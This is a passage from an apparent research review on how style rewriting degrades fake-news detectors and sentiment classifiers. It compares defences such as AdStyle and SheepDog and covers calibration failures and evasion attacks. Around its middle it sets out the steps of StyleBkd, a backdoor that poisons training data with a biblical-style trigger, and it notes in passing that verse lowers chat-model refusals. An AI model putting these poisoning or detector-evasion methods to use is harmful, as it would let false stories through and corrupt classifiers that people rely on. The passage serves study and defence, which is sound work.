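4. GPT-3.5 rewrites the whole training set under those three instructions, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites.

The score in the first step is |0.5 − AUC|, where AUC is the ranking score from the bot-detection experiment and 0.5 is chance. The search aims for an AUC of 0.5 and avoids much lower values because Park and colleagues reason that an instruction that reverses the detector's answers has probably damaged the content.

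By the second round, the search was producing instructions for styles that no news publisher uses, including "a haunting and macabre tone with a sense of impending horror and madness". The resulting rewrites still helped the detector with ordinary imitations of newspapers.

| AUC on restyled test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | COVID-19 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
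| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

AdStyle's lead was larger when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training articles, it scored 0.783, compared with 0.653 for SheepDog. AdStyle trains on the rewrites as ordinary labelled articles, without an alignment loss, so its results suggest that a detector can do without one.

Removing the list of scored instructions lowered AdStyle's average score over the four publishers on PolitiFact the most, from 0.940 to 0.883. Choosing at random among the proposed instructions lowered it only to 0.930, and omitting the check on meaning lowered it only to 0.931. The check may have had little effect because few rewrites made the original labels wrong, or because some wrong labels do little harm in training.

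GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, so detectors might have learned to handle only GPT-3.5's prose. Park and colleagues tested this by using Google's Gemini-Pro to write the attacks on the PolitiFact dataset. SheepDog scored 0.890 and AdStyle 0.912, while the ordinary detector scored 0.831. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to another model's writing.

They also tried an attack that asked for a summary without specifying a style. It lowered the ordinary detector's AUC on PolitiFact from 0.936 to 0.852, about as much as imitating a newspaper did on average. Rewriting itself may therefore cause much of the drop in AUC, although this is an imperfect control because a summary also drops content.

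### What ignoring style costs

When style correlates with the label in the articles a detector will classify, ignoring style discards useful evidence. Suppose one detector relies on style and correctly classifies about 80% of ordinary articles but only 20% of those whose style someone has reversed. Another relies on content and correctly classifies 75% of both. If a share *s* of articles is restyled, the first detector's accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6*s*, so the second is better once *s* exceeds 8.3%, or about one article in 12. A service that rarely receives restyled articles would lose accuracy by switching to the second.

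SheepDog learns to discount style without scoring lower on unaltered articles. It scored 88.4 on PolitiFact and 75.8 on GossipCop, both slightly higher than ordinary RoBERTa. On LUN, it scored 93.0 against RoBERTa's 82.1, so learning to discount style apparently raised the score by 11 points.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on LUN to its publishers. They report that none of the sites in the training set appear in the test set, so memorising the training sites' house styles does not help a detector on the test set. Detectors often face this situation, since new sites appear all the time. But Wu and colleagues also report that they divided LUN at random into training and test articles, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets. Their explanation holds only if the random division somehow kept the publishers apart.

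Extra training data may be part of the answer. SheepDog trains on three versions of each article, and extra versions like these often help a detector even without an attack. AdStyle also did slightly better than an ordinary detector on unaltered PolitiFact articles, with an AUC of 0.946 against 0.936. SheepDog may also have given up fewer cues than its term "style-agnostic training" implies. Its alignment loss discourages reliance only on features that GPT-3.5 changes when it alters the tone, so the detector can still use anything that survives the rewriting, such as a site's habitual subjects or the people it quotes.

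### Language models that are wrong and confident

A service can limit the harm from a detector's mistakes by sending uncertain cases to a person, but this works only if the detector's confidence falls when its accuracy does. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested the language models Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on the three datasets and four attack sets that Wu and colleagues had created. None of the models had been trained for the task. Each read an article and chose between "real" and "fake", labelled A and B. The order of the two options varied between articles to cancel any preference for one letter.

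The study measures calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Singh and colleagues sorted the *n* predictions into ten bins *B*ₘ by confidence and averaged the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here acc is the accuracy within a bin and conf is its average confidence, so zero means perfect calibration. In the table, sober rewrites have an objective or neutral tone, and emotive rewrites are sensational or emotionally triggering. Both are SheepDog's training rewrites, which Singh and colleagues compared with the original articles.

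| | Accuracy on original articles | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Calibration error on original articles | Change with sober rewrites | Change with emotive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PolitiFact | 74.4% | 33.3% | 0.120 | +0.027 | +0.355 |
| Llama, LUN | 86.9% | 37.1% | 0.016 | −0.016 | +0.316 |
| Llama, GossipCop | 59.6% | 32.8% | 0.173 | −0.026 | +0.302 |
| Qwen, PolitiFact | 76.7% | 32.2% | 0.182 | +0.042 | +0.319 |
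| Qwen, LUN | 88.7% | 40.7% | 0.070 | +0.100 | +0.404 |
| Qwen, GossipCop | 62.3% | 31.4% | 0.289 | −0.002 | +0.239 |
| Mistral, PolitiFact | 74.4% | 36.7% | 0.075 | +0.064 | +0.247 |
| Mistral, LUN | 77.3% | 40.3% | 0.048 | +0.078 | +0.262 |
| Mistral, GossipCop | 58.5% | 35.7% | 0.176 | +0.018 | +0.216 |

The strongest of the four attacks reduced accuracy to below 50% for all nine model-dataset pairs, by more than sampling error could explain. The models kept 56% to 69% of their original accuracy on average across the four attacks. Their confidence hardly changed and stayed near 95% on LUN, so calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. A service that sent only low-confidence articles to human reviewers would have missed most of these mistakes.

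Singh and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into a provisional answer. On original articles, an answer emerged about two thirds of the way through the network. The model's confidence then rose too high, and the last layers lowered it towards the true accuracy. This late correction failed on attacked articles.

Emotive rewrites did nearly all the damage. They raised calibration error by at least 0.216, compared with at most 0.100 for sober rewrites. Emotive rewrites also reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level, while sober rewrites raised it slightly on GossipCop.

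The four attack sets fit this pattern. Llama's accuracy on LUN was about 37% when real articles were rewritten in the style of the National Enquirer and about 59% when they were rewritten in the style of The Sun. Since both sets contained the same fake articles, which made up half of each set, the 22-point overall gap implies a gap of about 44 points on real articles. Singh and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for real and fake articles, and they note that they would need those figures to tell whether the models reversed their labels on both kinds or mainly misclassified one.

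That omission matters for the sober rewrites too, because overall accuracy can hide the errors an attacker wants. Tahmasebi and colleagues counted changed answers on GossipCop for a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 267 fake articles it had classified correctly, it labeled 128 as real after a neutral rewrite, but only 26 after a positive rewrite and 34 after a negative one. The pattern was reversed for the 633 real articles it had classified correctly. Neutral rewrites changed 81 of those answers to "fake", while the emotional rewrites changed 260 and 299. Neutral rewrites lowered overall accuracy only from 57% to 52%, but they caused the model to miss nearly half the fake articles it had detected, which makes them the most effective of the three for someone trying to spread a false story.

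Zero-shot language models, which are not trained for the task, seemed much steadier in experiments by Wan and colleagues. When the link between tone and label reversed, Llama 3's average accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 56.4%. But Llama 3 never trained on the skewed articles, so it could not learn the shortcut that severely reduced BERT's accuracy. The difference between formal and informal prose is also much milder than that between CNN and the National Enquirer, and accuracy that starts at 59% cannot fall far before it reaches chance.

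All of these models are small or several years old. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on real articles from GossipCop. GPT-5.2 misclassified 20.9% of celebrity gossip as fake, but only 12.1% of hard news, such as crime and politics. DeepSeek's figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. The other two models made few mistakes on either.

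If style caused the gap, rewriting the gossip as hard news should have closed it. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 articles this way, and nine of the ten checked had kept their key facts. DeepSeek called five of the 50 fake before the rewriting and five afterwards, but only two articles were in both groups. GPT-5.2's count rose from 11 to 16. These small shifts may be partly noise, since DeepSeek changed its answer on 94 of 249 articles when Lai asked again. The rewrites were also 40% shorter, so they may have lost supporting detail. In their explanations, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, an objection to the subject matter that a change of tone would not remove. The experiment did not include sensational rewrites, which did the most harm to the smaller models.

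The evidence that emotive style misleads language models has the same gap as the evidence on labels. GPT-3.5's entailment check covered only the objective rewrites, so nobody verified the sensational ones that hurt performance. If GPT-3.5 exaggerated claims or invented quotations to make a true report sensational, "fake" might sometimes have been the correct label.

Singh and colleagues also caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and that its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. If every article acquires the same alarmist voice, they add, the differences that separated real from fake may disappear. Results from Park and colleagues are consistent with this. When they restyled the PolitiFact test set in the style of one publisher at a time, GPT-4's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for CNN and to 0.60 for the National Enquirer. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks articles, so a uniform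 shift in scores towards "fake" would not have changed it. The tabloid rewrites must therefore have made real and fake articles harder to tell apart.

The other caveat is the lack of a control task. Sensational rewrites might make a language model worse at any judgment, including ones unrelated to truth. Singh and colleagues say the most important remaining experiment is to give the same models the same rewrites and ask for the topic of each article. If topic accuracy fell as sharply, the difficulty would be the unusual prose itself, and the results would provide little evidence about whether the models treat style as a sign of truth.

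## Unfamiliar style as an alternative explanation

The control task missing from the 2026 news study would also help explain StyleAdv's results. A classifier might label a biblical-sounding film review positive because it learned to associate biblical style with praise. Or it might do worse on any text unlike its training data, a difference known as distribution shift. In that case, legal prose might work as well as biblical prose.

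### What each explanation predicts

A link between a style and a label should cause errors in one direction. If a classifier treats biblical style as a sign of praise, it will call more negative reviews positive after restyling, and fewer positive reviews negative. Unfamiliar text should cause errors in both directions, because the classifier has lost some of the evidence it uses and has to guess more often. These invented figures show why accuracy alone can't separate the two:

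| | Positive reviews called negative | Negative reviews called positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| Restyled, if the style is only unfamiliar | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Restyled, if the classifier links the style with praise | 2% | 28% | 85% |

Errors in one direction don't prove that the classifier links biblical style to a particular label. The classifier may fall back on one label when it is unsure, in which case any strange text would cause the same errors. To show that biblical style in particular matters, researchers would need to find an equally unfamiliar style that doesn't have this effect.

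Unfamiliar prose should cause errors on every task, whereas a learned link between style and label would be specific to one task. StyleAdv flipped many predictions on all three of its tasks, including news topic classification, whose labels have no obvious connection with scripture or song lyrics. Researchers have also reported that chat models refuse fewer harmful requests when the requests are in verse.

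A classifier can learn a link between a style and a label only from training texts that contain the style. Fake news detectors train on both sober and sensational articles, so they can learn one, and their errors are consistent with it. In the GossipCop test by Tahmasebi and colleagues, a neutral tone mostly made a Llama model accept fake articles, and an emotional tone mostly made it reject real ones. Film reviews contain very little biblical language, so BERT could hardly have learned from SST-2 that a biblical style signals a favourable review, though it could still react to single words such as "mighty". Qi and colleagues did not report StyleAdv's flips separately for positive and negative reviews, so it is unknown whether BERT's errors favoured one label.

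A third possible cause of the errors is that style transfer damaged the text's meaning. This is easy to mistake for the effect of unfamiliar style, because it can also produce errors in both directions and on any task.

### One rewrite per sentence

Tests without a search show more clearly how much a style affects a model. In an early test on chat models, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used STRAP to rewrite 872 sentences from SST-2 in four styles. The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the sentiment of each rewrite without any examples to learn from. STRAP rewrote each sentence twice per style, once choosing the most likely word every time (*p* = 0) and once sampling more freely (*p* = 0.6). Two milder rewrites changed only individual words.

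| Accuracy on SST-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| Shakespearean words swapped in | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Tweets, *p* = 0 | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| Tweets, *p* = 0.6 | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Shakespeare, *p* = 0 | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| Shakespeare, *p* = 0.6 | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Bible, *p* = 0 | 71.0% | 84.5% |
| Bible, *p* = 0.6 | 63.1% | 83.1% |
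| Romantic poetry, *p* = 0 | 68.6% | 86.0% |
| Romantic poetry, *p* = 0.6 | 69.3% | 85.8% |

GPT-4's largest accuracy loss, 11 points, could reflect the same weakness as StyleAdv's flip rate of more than 90%. The accuracies come from one fixed rewrite per sentence, while StyleAdv could try 50 and needed only one to succeed. They also include sentences that the models got wrong before any rewriting. For biblical style at *p* = 0.6, the figures imply that between 12% and 18% of GPT-4's correct answers became wrong. Over 50 tries per sentence, errors that frequent could add up to a very high success rate.

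Unfamiliar style could explain why tweets harmed the classifiers less than biblical, poetic or Shakespearean rewrites did, since tweets are common online. Damaged meaning could explain the difference nearly as well, because STRAP's tweets also stay closer to the original sentences than its rewrites in the other three styles do.

The word swaps help separate these two causes. Replacing "do" with "doth" makes a sentence look archaic but keeps nearly all of its meaning. Such swaps lower GPT-3.5's score by about five points and GPT-4's by less than two. Full Shakespearean rewrites at *p* = 0.6 lower GPT-3.5's score by 24 points and GPT-4's by 11. Odd vocabulary therefore explains only a small part of the loss, and the rest comes from unfamiliar sentence structure, lost meaning or both.

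Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models eight labelled examples before each sentence. GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% on the freely sampled biblical rewrites when the examples were ordinary film reviews, and 71.3% when they were reviews in biblical style. Matching the style added about the same amount for Shakespeare and poetry, but nothing for tweets. This is consistent with GPT-3.5 having trouble with rare styles, though labelled examples could also correct a bias towards one label. GPT-4 gained at most 1.4 points from examples in the matching style.

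### Where stronger models stop improving

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested 16 later models on the same rewrites in *aiXamine*, a platform for testing language models. They did not report accuracy on the original sentences, so the closest available baseline is accuracy on the misspelled versions, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.6 points. The table shows results for six of the models on the freely sampled rewrites.

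| Accuracy | Misspellings | Tweets | Shakespeare | Romantic poetry | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 94.5% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.6% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 92.9% | 89.6% | 82.3% | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 92.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 92.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.3% | 89.7% | 82.3% | 84.4% | 79.5% |

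The scores for biblical style are close together. Llama-3.2-3B has 3 billion parameters and is far weaker than Grok 3 at most tasks, but it scores only four points lower. None of the six models is more than half a point ahead of GPT-4, which was two years old by then. If unfamiliar style were the main difficulty, stronger models with broader training should have done clearly better.

A likelier reason for the plateau is that many of the rewrites no longer fit their original labels. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren) asked people about STRAP's biblical rewrites of SST-2 and found that the original label still fitted 80% of them, which is about how often these models agreed with the original labels. The raters saw a different sample, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that style had little additional effect on the better models. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labels only 63% of the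 time, well below the human figure, so it probably did have trouble with the style itself.

Style transfer can change or remove a review's verdict, as one test sentence shows. The original says that a film, "although laced with humor", is "a refreshingly serious look at young women". One Shakespearean version calls it "a soberly sad look on young women", which does not read as praise. One poetic version breaks off at "the film's young ladies' view" and gives no verdict. A model could reasonably label the Shakespearean version negative, but the benchmark would count that as an error. If different models failed on the same sentences, that would point to bad rewrites. This would be easy to check, but Deniz and colleagues report only totals.

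Several of the other models did much worse, and one version of Qwen2.5 scored 14% overall. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so that model must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Its score therefore does not measure how well it understands verse or scripture.

### Planting a link between style and label

Attacks on training data show that a classifier can learn to link a style with a label if someone arranges the data to teach it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that some feature, called the trigger, will later produce a label of the attacker's choice. StyleBkd, the second attack by Qi and colleagues, uses a style as the trigger. It works as follows:

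1. For each style, the attacker trains the victim model to tell original texts from texts that STRAP has rewritten in that style, and picks the style that the model recognises best.
2. STRAP rewrites some of the training texts in this style, and the attacker gives them all the target label, which was "positive" for film reviews.
3. The model trains on the mixture. Besides its normal task, it has to predict whether each text is one of the planted ones.
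4. To use the backdoor, the attacker restyles a new text before submitting it.

With biblical style as the trigger, BERT labeled 94.7% of restyled negative reviews as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by only about three points, to 88.6%. The attack success rate was between 90% and 98% across all three tasks and three victim models.

The styles that BERT recognised best also made the best triggers. Poetry, Shakespeare and lyrics succeeded about 92% of the time, while tweets, the style BERT distinguished least well from ordinary reviews, succeeded 72.3%. The extra prediction in the third step made little difference. Without it, biblical style still succeeded 92.2% of the time, so BERT learned the pattern from the labels alone.

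In these experiments, BERT learned to separate human sentences from STRAP's output. STRAP may leave traces in that output, such as clumsy repetitions, so the results don't show that BERT recognised biblical style itself. Qi and colleagues don't report a simple check, which would be to train a model with a biblical trigger and test it on STRAP's Shakespearean rewrites. If those also set off the backdoor, the model would have learned to detect STRAP or archaic language in general.

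Classifiers may also use subject matter as a clue. *Style or Content?* (2026) addresses this problem with parallel English translations of the Bible, which cover the same verses in different words. Its classifiers have to tell the translations apart, and the experimenters control how much content the translations share in the training data.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that models represent style. It describes a direction in the internal state of a Llama model that runs from casual to formal. In a test on 20 matched pairs of new sentences, half about good outcomes and half about bad ones, this direction ordered the formal and casual sentences correctly in 18 pairs. Random directions did so in about 10. The test is small, but a person, not a style transfer system, wrote the sentences, and nobody had planted a trigger in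 the model.

LISM, a backdoor attack from 2022, also uses a linguistic style as its trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports that the approach works on classifiers built from large language models, and that a language model's rewrites make better planted examples than STRAP's. All these attackers created the link between style and label on purpose, so their success is not evidence that ordinary training creates one.

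### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

Shen and colleagues argued that most of StyleBkd's success has nothing to do with the planted trigger. The usual success rate counts every restyled text that receives the attacker's label, including texts that an untouched classifier would also have got wrong. They proposed subtracting those errors:

ASRD = |ASR(*f*ₚ, *T*ₚ) − ASR(*f*_c, *T*ₚ)|

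ASR is the attack success rate, and ASRD is the attack success rate difference. *T*ₚ is the set of restyled test texts, *f*ₚ is a model trained on data with planted examples, and *f*_c is a model trained on clean data. The table gives some of the results for BERT. The grammar trigger is an unusual sentence structure that SCPN imposes on each text, and the last row uses inserted trigger words.

| Texts receiving the attacker's label | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
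|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, biblical style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Hate speech, biblical style | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| News topics, biblical style | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 |
| Film reviews, grammar trigger | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| News topics, grammar trigger | 6.0% | 94.1% | 88.1 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |

If the first three rows are right, biblical style makes a clean BERT misclassify text most of the time, and the backdoor adds very little. Shen and colleagues attribute the errors to unfamiliar text and to rewrites that changed the correct label. They support the first explanation with a perplexity test, which marked 21.1% of the film reviews in poetic style as unlike the training data.

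Other backdoor studies would also benefit from a comparison with a clean model. But the clean figures for style are hard to believe. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, BERT labeled only 17.0% of the biblical-style rewrites of negative reviews as positive, even with a few planted examples in its training data. Shen and colleagues report 80.0% without any planted examples.

The news figure conflicts with StyleAdv's result. Three quarters of the news items in the test set belong to categories other than World, the attacker's target. If a single biblical rewrite moved 83% of those to World, it would flip roughly 60% of all items. StyleAdv could try up to 50 rewrites in five styles, including biblical, and any wrong label counted as a success, but it flipped only 58.4% of BERT's predictions.

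The causes that Shen and colleagues propose don't fully account for their totals either. In poetic style, the clean BERT gave 79.5% of film reviews the attacker's label. Even if it misjudged all of the 21.1% that looked unfamiliar, changed labels or some other cause would have to account for another 58 points. STRAP rewrites text more faithfully into the style of song lyrics than into the other three styles in the test, yet lyrics have the highest clean figure for film reviews, at 85.3%. That would make sense if the figures were accuracies, since faithful rewrites are easier to label correctly, but it makes little sense for error rates. The backdoored figures for biblical style also match, to the second decimal place, those that Qi and colleagues published, so the clean and backdoored columns may not come from the same test run.

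If the clean figure is 17%, the backdoor would account for about 78 of the 94.7 points for biblical style on film reviews. This estimate combines figures from two studies, but it is close to the difference of 73 points that Shen and colleagues report for the grammar trigger. The planted link would then account for most of the effect, and StyleBkd would remain good evidence that a classifier can learn such a link.

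The grammar rows are more believable, and they help test whether unfamiliar text harms every task. When texts were rewritten in the same kind of odd syntax, classifiers gave the attacker's target label to 25.5% of film reviews but only 6.0% of news items. The gap arises partly because a wrong label on a news item counts only if it is the target. Rewriting may also have widened it by changing the meaning of some reviews, since Yan and colleagues found that 38% of SCPN's rewrites no longer fitted their original labels.

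### Changing the register and keeping the facts

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the effect of unfamiliar style in a setting where style could not become linked to the label. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and casual internet English with fillers like "tbh". They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

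The probes were trained only on textbook prose, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so they could not have learned to associate casual English, for example, with wrong answers. Any drop in performance in the other registers must come from unfamiliarity or from faults in the rewriting, and removing the least faithful of the incorrect-answer rewrites did not change the result.

Averaged over four language models, the probes' AUC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones fell moderately, by about 0.10, in the three unfamiliar registers, with the largest drop in clinical shorthand. New medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03. Questions from two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Format did not explain the larger drop, according to a test that rewrote questions into the original exam's format.

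A text can be unfamiliar in several ways at once, and register is not necessarily the most harmful. In StyleAdv, for example, a biblical rewrite of a film review differs from the training data in vocabulary, sentence structure, grammatical quality and often subject. However, the probes are not ordinary text classifiers, and a patient's plain English is much closer to textbook prose than scripture is to a film review.

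Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, looked at the direction of the errors. They asked 11 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters whether a table or figure supported a claim from a scientific paper. Each claim appeared once with the original evidence, which supported it, and once with altered evidence, which refuted it. Because each claim had both labels, differences between true and false claims could not come from their wording.

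The models answered ten times per case, and the share of "support" answers was used as the probability of "support". If a new style merely confused a model, this probability should fall for supported claims and rise for refuted ones. If the model treated the style as a sign of truth, it should rise for both.

A cautious tone raised the probability in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.06 for supported claims and 0.02 to 0.09 for refuted ones. Inserting one cautious word, such as "approximately", had a smaller effect in the same direction. Attempts to make claims more convincing to reviewers lowered the probability for supported claims in six models, while corrections to grammar and fluency had little effect. This pattern doesn't look like confusion. Cautious academic prose is also very familiar to language models, so a distribution shift is an unlikely cause.

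A classifier may also be right to change its output if the rewrite changed the meaning of the text. For example, "roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%", so a careful reader should also accept the hedged claim more readily. Wu, Ho and colleagues still found shifts after removing the rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons, but their filter could not catch every change of meaning. Four researchers on the team judged 81.8% of a sample of rewrites consistent with the originals, but often disagreed about which ones were not.

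The shifts seldom changed the predicted label, because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell clearly in only a few cases. Like the other tests with fixed rewrites, the 2026 study did not search for the wording that would lower accuracy the most, so it does not show how the models would perform against an attacker who did.
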